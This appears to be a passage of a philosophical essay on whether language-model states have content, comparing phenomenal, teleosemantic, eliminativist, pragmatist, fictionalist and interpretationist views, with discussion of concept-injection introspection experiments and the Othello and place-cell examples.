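Neander defends her verdicts with principles taken from scientific explanations of perception, such as the principle that a perceptual state must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents. Mendelovici and Bourget object that this principle is already a vague causal theory of content, so it can't independently support one. But their own checks, by introspection and psychological role, aren't wholly neutral either, since anyone who doubts that introspection reveals the nature of colours will doubt the verdicts they draw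 from it.

Neander accepts that, on her theory, colour experiences represent ways of reflecting light. Mendelovici and Bourget think this consequence shows that she has explained something other than the aboutness of tasting coffee, though they grant that she may have explained what cognitive scientists call representation. So the choice between the two theories depends largely on whether a good scientific explanation can overrule what people seem to notice in their own experiences.

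### Piccinini's objection

Piccinini, in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, considers the phenomenal intentionality theory a nonstarter as a general account because so much intentionality is unconscious. The encyclopedia gives an example that supports this view, adapted from Christopher Peacocke. A man says he isn't sexist, and his conscious thoughts are non-sexist, but he plainly behaves in sexist ways. We would naturally say he has sexist beliefs he isn't conscious of. Searle's account has trouble explaining those beliefs, because the conscious thoughts the man is disposed to have are non-sexist.

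Piccinini would explain unconscious intentionality first, in terms of internal representations with functions and contents, and bring in consciousness where an explanation needs it. If his order is right, a lack of consciousness isn't enough reason to say that a model's states are about nothing.

Mendelovici replied in the comments under his post. She and Bourget distinguish a "hard" problem of aboutness from several "easy" ones. The hard problem is to explain what people notice when they think that 2 + 2 = 4 or see a blue cup. Explaining what neuroscientists mean by "representation" is one of the easy problems. Solving it would solve the hard problem only if the two phenomena are the same, and she thinks that assuming this risks changing the subject.

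Piccinini answered that he is interested in the hard problem too. Conscious and unconscious states share important features, such as being directed at things that are false or don't exist. He thinks it would be unfair to define the problem so narrowly that progress on these features doesn't count. Mendelovici and Bourget argue that such abstract features can occur where there is no intentionality.

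She is right that shared features don't prove a shared nature. But a difference in consciousness doesn't prove a difference in nature either, so both of them need an argument for their view of whether the states share a nature. Her main argument is the mismatch problem, which is most persuasive for colours and similar qualities. It is much weaker for the sexist man's belief, which is about the abilities of women.

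### Planting a concept

A model might itself meet the clauses of Mendelovici's definition by noticing something in its own states and describing it with words like "about". But its words alone are poor evidence of this, because a model trained on human text would learn to describe itself that way whether or not there was anything to notice.

A better test is to change an internal state and see whether the model's report changes too. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He sets four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own earlier output, and it must have registered the state internally before reporting it.

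The last condition is the hardest to test. If a researcher makes a model more likely to print "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that word has become likely. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model detected an injected thought at all, since a tendency to print "love" wouldn't by itself lead it to answer "yes".

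He obtained a vector for each of 50 words by giving the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracting the average result for other words:

*v*(bread) = *h*(bread) − average of *h*(other words)

Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, then added a vector representing a concept to its activations while it answered. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought.

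The vectors might have made the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. To check, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. The model might also have said "yes" because that answer let it go on to talk about the concept. When he allowed it to talk about any concept after answering "no", it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

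But the model often failed. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

In another experiment, he inserted the word "bread" as the model's own answer where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But when he had also injected the vector for "bread" at an earlier point, the model accepted the word as intended. Its explanation therefore depended on its earlier internal states as well as on the text of the conversation.

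### Where the ability comes from

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the main experiment with 500 concepts on open-weight models. It distinguishes detecting an injected thought from naming the concept. The results for the 27-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 show why trials without an injection matter.

| Version of the model | Claims to detect a thought after an injection | Claims to detect one without an injection |
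|---|---|---|
| Before chatbot training | About 40% | 42.3% |
| After chatbot training | 10.8% | 0% |
| After chatbot training, with a direction linked to refusals removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Before chatbot training, the model claimed to detect an injected thought about as often when there was none as when there was one, so its claims looked introspective but were unrelated to the injections. After chatbot training, it made far fewer claims, all of them after real injections. It detected and correctly named the concept in only 4.6% of trials, and in 24.1% after the researchers removed the direction linked to refusals.

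The researchers could test versions of another model, OLMo, saved at each stage of training. Training it to imitate good answers didn't enable it to distinguish trials with injections from ordinary ones. The ability appeared when developers trained it on pairs of answers to make it more likely to give the better one. No single subject covered by the pairs was essential.

The researchers also traced how Gemma 3 produces its "yes" and "no". Some components in the layers just after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later components that would otherwise lead to the answer "no". Naming the concept depends mostly on other processing in later layers. When the researchers presented the same question as part of a story, or as a conversation between characters called Alice and Bob, the model also claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there.

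### Detecting a state and noticing its aboutness

Components that respond to many kinds of disturbance can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is about. The model may then name bread only because a vector taken from a prompt about bread makes the word "bread" more likely. So a model could report "I detect a thought about bread" without detecting that any of its states was about something.

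Lindsey's results with random vectors support this caution. At a high injection strength, Opus 4.1 claimed to detect an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, although there was no reason to think the vectors stood for anything. It named things such as mirrors and water, with no discernible pattern. People can also be wrong about what they are thinking of, but these trials show that a model can correctly detect a disturbance and describe it as a thought about water when the disturbance may not be about anything.

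Even if a model noticed a feature of its own states and called it "aboutness", that feature might differ in nature from the one people call by that name. Being able to report a state doesn't make that state about anything. A phone can accurately report that its battery is low, and the report depends on the battery's charge, but the charge isn't about anything. A state can also be about something without being reportable, since a young child may think about her mother long before she can notice that she is doing so.

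Some philosophers hold that a state is conscious when its owner has a thought about being in it. On their view, evidence that a model internally registers its own states, as Lindsey's fourth condition requires, would also be evidence of consciousness. Lindsey says he hasn't directly shown that models do this, and he takes no position on whether they have experiences. Mendelovici couldn't easily use this theory of consciousness. The thought about the first state would be intentional, so on the strong thesis it would have to be conscious too. That would require another thought about it, and so on without end.

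For a follower of Neander or Shea, the experiments are evidence about how a model uses its states, but they also raise a question about function. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives no sign that developers trained these models to report injected thoughts. If a state represents only what training selected it to respond to, the components that detect an injection may respond to injected thoughts without representing them. They might instead have the broader function of checking whether an internal state fits the conversation. To find out, researchers would have to study what these components do in ordinary conversations without injections.

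## How eliminativists classify model states

Mendelovici, Neander and Shea disagree about which states are about something, but all think some are. Rosenberg thinks none are, so he can classify a model's state without finding out whether the model is conscious or what its training selected. But he still has to say what researchers have found when they read information out of a brain or a model. His main example is how a rat's brain tracks the rat's location.

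### Reading a rat's location

Place cells in a rat's hippocampus combine signals from neurons in a neighbouring region, some of which respond to the shape and size of the rat's surroundings and others to its direction and speed. Rosenberg reports that a neuroscientist who sees which place cells are firing can tell where the rat is and which way it is heading, and can predict which of several paths it will choose. The brain stores firing sequences in the prefrontal cortex, compressed about a hundredfold in time and sometimes reversed. When these sequences return to the hippocampus, they combine with activity that reflects past rewards and punishments, and this combined activity determines which way the rat goes.

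The scientist doesn't need to know anything about the rat's past, and there is no code to decipher, as there would be with a message in Morse. The activity varies only in which neurons fire, in what order and how strongly. Rosenberg concludes that the firing does for the rat exactly what a belief about its location would do, without being about anything. Human brains contain the same types of neuron in a similar arrangement, so he thinks the same is true of people.

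This evidence counts more against beliefs than against aboutness. Folk psychology explains actions by beliefs and desires whose contents fit together, and Rosenberg finds nothing in the brain that pairs states by their contents. A critic could agree and still say that the firing is about the rat's location. The critic can also accept that the firing has its effects only through its order and strength, because anyone who thinks physical states have content expects them to work physically.

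Rosenberg needs his opacity test to rule out content, and the firing fails that test. If the rat last found food in the north corner, nothing in the firing makes "the north corner" a better description than "the place where the food was".

### Two readings of Shea

Neuroscientists regularly say that place cells represent locations. Rosenberg thinks they have redefined "represent", and he accepts Shea's account of what they mean by it. On that account, a representation is roughly an internal component whose correspondence with the surroundings explains how the animal succeeds at a task. In Rosenberg's view, the word names a useful causal role, which a component can play without being about anything.

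Rosenberg also points to four features that Shea sets aside because they belong to whole persons' mental states: consciousness, justification for the person, a role in giving reasons to other people, and a sentence-like structure. Since folk psychology is about whole persons, Rosenberg takes Shea's exclusion of these features as a tacit admission that neuroscience provides no foundation for it.

On the opposing reading, Shea explains content rather than replacing it. In a passage that Rosenberg quotes, Shea writes that "content is fixed by the exploitable relations carried by components". He mentions the four features to pick out representations whose content doesn't depend on those features, which presupposes that the representations have content. Similarly, a biologist can set lungs aside to study respiration in yeast without denying that yeast respires.

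This is the more natural reading of Shea's words. Rosenberg could accept it and reply that what Shea has explained isn't content. Suppose a rat is in the south corner, but its place cells fire as they normally do in the north corner, and it turns the wrong way. Shea can say that the firing misrepresented the rat's location. Rosenberg can agree that the mismatch explains the wrong turn, but he wouldn't call it misrepresentation. They disagree about whether a state has to be opaque to have content.

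Rosenberg also says that the neurons don't map the animal's surroundings "in any sense". This is hard to reconcile with his acceptance of Shea's analysis, which counts a match in structure as one way of representing and takes some of its most detailed examples from the same research. He may only mean that the cells aren't arranged in the brain like the places they respond to, but the connections between them could still match the layout of a room.

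### From the rat to the Othello model

The argument about the rat carries over to the Othello model's board state in five steps:

1. A probe can read the board from the model's vectors, as a neuroscientist can read the rat's location from its place cells.
2. Changing those vectors changes which moves the model predicts, so they guide what it does.
3. Arithmetic on the vectors accounts for every step from there to the predicted move.
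4. Nothing in that arithmetic makes "E6 holds a disc of the player to move" a better description than another that fits the same lists of moves.
5. So the vectors hold usable information about the board, but they aren't about the board.

Step 2 has better support for the model than Rosenberg provides for the rat, because he mostly describes reading and prediction, whereas researchers have altered the model's state and observed the result. Shea would object to step 4. He would choose the description that explains why the model predicts legal moves, and that description mentions the disc. Rosenberg would answer, as he does about the rat, that explaining success isn't enough for content.

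Rosenberg's 2022 paper discusses brains, not language models, so this verdict is an inference from his published view. There are few other eliminativists to consult. Neander remarks in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* that eliminativists about all intentionality are hard to find, because most authors deny only one kind, as Churchland denied beliefs.

Eliminativists would probably classify the model and the brain the same way, since on their view both hold information that guides behaviour and neither has content. Rosenberg accepts that people have conscious experiences, so he could still say that a model differs from a person in having none. But he couldn't use that difference to argue that a person's thought is about Paris and the model's Paris activity isn't, because he denies that the person's thought is about Paris.

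*The Genealogy of Content or the Future of an Illusion* (Rosenberg, 2015) traces the illusion that thoughts are about things to the illusion that language is about things. If that is right, a machine that produces fluent language should create the same illusion, which could explain why chatbots seem to have thoughts.

### Denying content only to models

Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's outputs mean nothing, but they are contrasting models with speakers who have the right intentions. This differs from the eliminativism of Rosenberg, who thinks nobody's intentions have content. *Talking about Large Language Models* also contrasts models with people, warning that a chatbot can seem to be a thinking creature although such systems are "fundamentally not like us".

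Anyone who denies content to models but not to people has to identify a relevant difference between them. A common proposal is that a model merely predicts the next token, or merely multiplies matrices, so we don't need beliefs or understanding to explain what it does. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that this sort of explanation debunks talk of mental states only if accepting it means rejecting the mental explanation and it is the better of the two.

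Critics of eliminativism doubt that mechanistic and mental explanations usually compete. Neurons can explain why a woman reached for a glass, yet most people still think she reached for it because she was thirsty. Someone who says that matrix multiplication rules out beliefs must either say the same about neurons or explain why the cases differ. Facts about training don't obviously compete with mental explanations either. A model that predicts the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is completing an argument, and it may have learned to do so by reasoning.

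The debunking explanation is simpler because it posits no mental states, but it fits any output. Suppose a model correctly says where a character in a story will look for a toy that someone moved without her knowing. If the model can work out what other people believe, it should do well on new stories too. But knowing only that it predicts tokens gives us no reason to expect either success or failure.

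Debunking works better for a model's reports of experience, because its training on human text plausibly explains them. But a model's mistakes are often weaker evidence than they seem. A model that miscounts the letter "r" in "strawberry" may have received the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to its letters.

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Henry Shevlin (2026), one of Grzankowski's co-authors, compares the debunking argument with how scientists explain vision. He uses David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry it out. A complete account at one of these levels doesn't make the others redundant, and a psychological description may be useful as well.

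Rosenberg avoids the charge of treating models unfairly because he debunks human beliefs too. He also has a reason to think that folk psychology competes with accounts of the mechanism, since it posits causes that he thinks the brain doesn't contain. That reason doesn't apply to content as Shea describes it. Shea explains why the firing of the place cells leads to success without adding another cause, so his explanation doesn't compete with an account of the mechanism.

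Grzankowski and colleagues defend a "modest inflationism", the view that we may attribute undemanding kinds of belief and desire to models but should be more cautious about consciousness. Their example of an undemanding account of belief is Fodor's, which requires contentful states. A global eliminativist will say that neither models nor people have such states, and the paper doesn't try to refute this view.

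### Content as a gloss

A scientist could agree with Rosenberg that content isn't real and still find it useful to talk as if it were. Neander calls this view content pragmatism. She borrows the phrase "keep content as a gloss" from Frances Egan, though she isn't trying to reproduce Egan's view exactly.

Neander uses the example of a toad, which hunts long things that move lengthwise, as worms do. When the toad sees one, certain cells in its brain fire rapidly. The firing might represent prey, food or something worm-like. If it represents food, it misrepresents a strip of cardboard moving lengthwise, but not if it represents something worm-like. A pragmatist thinks there is no fact about which of these it represents. She might say "prey" to explain the toad's place in its habitat, "food" to explain why the response is adaptive, and "worm-like" to explain how the toad's vision works.

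Neander answers that only the last of these explains a capacity of the toad's mind. An ecologist can call crickets the toad's prey without supposing that the toad represents them as prey. Neander also argues that the pragmatist's position is unstable. The pragmatist says that the right gloss depends on what researchers aim to explain, but an aim is itself about something, so the pragmatist has assumed real intentionality without explaining it. A pragmatist who expects scientists to give up the gloss eventually is still an eliminativist. If the pragmatist instead expects the gloss to remain useful overall in the long run, it seems reasonable to conclude that content is real.

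A pragmatist could answer the point about aims by limiting her view to the states that cognitive scientists posit, or to the states of models. Researchers' aims would then really be about things, though she would still have to explain how. Lasting usefulness also may not show that something is real, since physicists may always find it useful to calculate with frictionless planes, which don't exist. Egan suggested a reply of this kind, that ascribing content is a form of idealisation.

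But a frictionless plane resembles a real, slippery one, so a pragmatist has to say what the gloss resembles in a toad or an AI model. The obvious candidate is a correspondence that explains success. If she chooses that, she differs from Shea mainly in whether she calls the correspondence "content".

### Stances and fictions

Rosenberg accepts that talk of beliefs is useful for making predictions, but he denies that its usefulness makes it true. In 2015 he called attributing content "basically a heuristic device for predicting the behavior of higher vertebrates".

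Daniel Dennett, an interpretationist, thinks something really has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts its behaviour and no simpler approach would do as well. In what he calls the intentional stance, we attribute to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have and predict that it will act rationally on them. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, likewise hold that we attribute understanding to other people because it lets us predict them without knowing the underlying mechanics, and they ask when it would make sense to do the same for models.

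Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, applies Dennett's test to ChatGPT 3.5. It told him that the novelist Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and which town a fan should visit to see where Balzac married. All the answers fitted. Frankish thinks we could have predicted them only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. (In another trial, it said that he married in Paris.)

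Frankish sees no reason to think that the model wants to inform anyone, because it has no needs that communication could serve. The only basic desire he attributes to it is to play a "chat game" of producing suitable replies, much as a chess computer wants only to play chess. He also considers whether its beliefs are about Balzac or about the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv". He suspects that both attributions would yield the same predictions. If so, on his approach, they describe the same pattern.

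By the same reasoning, there would be no further fact about whether a model's beliefs concern Paris or sentences containing its name. This doesn't settle what the Paris activity is about, because the stance applies to the whole model, and Frankish stresses that the beliefs he attributes need not be explicitly encoded anywhere inside it.

A fictionalist uses attributions of mental states to predict a model's behavior but denies that they are true. Shanahan and colleagues recommend thinking of chatbots as playing roles, and Shevlin considers a stronger version, in which there are no mental states behind the role. This version makes good sense of some of a model's false claims about itself. For example, when Anthropic had Claude run a vending business in its offices, Claude said it would make deliveries in "a blue blazer and a red tie", which is easy to understand as something said in character.

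Shevlin's main objection is that an improvised character behaves predictably because a real actor decides what the character does. If there is no actor behind the chatbot, it is unclear why the fiction predicts its behavior so well. Patterns copied from human writing might explain the behavior of a model that has only been pre-trained, because it tends to drift from one voice to another. He finds this explanation less convincing for an assistant that keeps a stable personality while it responds to users' images and searches the web. An eliminativist could reply that fine-tuning made some of the copied patterns more stable. That may well be true, but it isn't enough to explain sensible responses to new material.

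### The case for full attribution

At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from the observation that when you ask it for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers "Paris". On their view, anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and whatever knows something also believes it. Answering is also an action, which requires an intention, which in turn requires a goal. They set consciousness aside.

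Like Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever reject the inference from "the model predicts text" to "the model just predicts text". A van Gogh painting consists of pigments in oil, but nobody would conclude from this that it is just pigments in oil.

Rosenberg could accept the links between these mental states and draw the opposite conclusion to Cappelen and Dever's. If nobody believes anything, then nobody knows anything or understands questions, and neither does ChatGPT. Both views still treat models and people alike.

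The weakest point in their argument is its starting observation. Everyone can see that ChatGPT prints "Paris", but the other side disputes whether it understands the question. They reply that we know other people have minds without examining their brains, so we shouldn't demand more of a model. But other people resemble us in body and history, which is some evidence that their answers have causes like ours. Developers trained the model to produce humanlike text, so its humanlike answers are weaker evidence than a person's.

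If Cappelen and Dever are right, the model knows things about Paris, but it doesn't follow that any particular activity inside it is about Paris. They say their conclusions don't depend on the model's inner workings.

### One sentence in eight versions

Researchers often call a direction in a model's activity a "feature". One of them might report, "This feature represents Paris." The table shows how people with different views would rewrite that sentence.

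| View | Rewritten sentence | What happens to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shea's theory, read as a theory of content | This feature is about Paris, because its correspondence with the city explains the model's correct answers. | Keeps prediction, success and error |
| Global eliminativism | This feature rises with certain strings, and changing it changes which strings the model prints. | Keeps prediction and control, loses error |
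| Denial for models only | This feature carries information about Paris, but it isn't about Paris as a person's thought is. | Keeps prediction and control, but needs a relevant difference from people |
| Content pragmatism | It helps to treat this feature as representing Paris when we explain the model's answers about geography. | Keeps error, relative to a purpose |
| Fictionalism | In the story in which the model is a knowledgeable assistant, this feature is its thought of Paris. | Keeps quick predictions, but doesn't explain why the story works |
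| Intentional stance | The model has beliefs about Paris, and this feature helps to produce the behaviour that reveals them. | Keeps predictions about the whole model, loses the feature's own content |
| "Merely next-token prediction" | This feature is just part of a computation that predicts the next token. | Loses whatever distinguishes this feature from others |
| Full attribution | The model knows that Paris is the capital of France. | Explains the answer, but not the feature's part in it |

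An eliminativist can't say that a feature is more active in texts about Paris, because on her view no text is about anything, so she mentions strings instead. She could list "Paris", "the French capital" and "the city on the Seine", but the list doesn't explain why the feature responds to these strings and not to others. The ordinary explanation is that they all refer to the same city. Rosenberg could say instead that people have used all of them as signals to coordinate their dealings with one place. That might restore the explanation, but this relation between the strings and the place would then explain much of what reference ordinarily explains.

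The eliminativist also has to describe errors differently. Suppose the feature's activation rises when a text names Paris, the Trojan prince, and the model then prints something about the Seine. A follower of Shea can say that the feature misrepresented the text as being about the city. The eliminativist can say that the activation rose with a string that doesn't usually precede "Seine", and that lowering it makes the model print something else. That is enough to repair the fault, but she can call it a fault only in the sense that the model printed something its users would correct.
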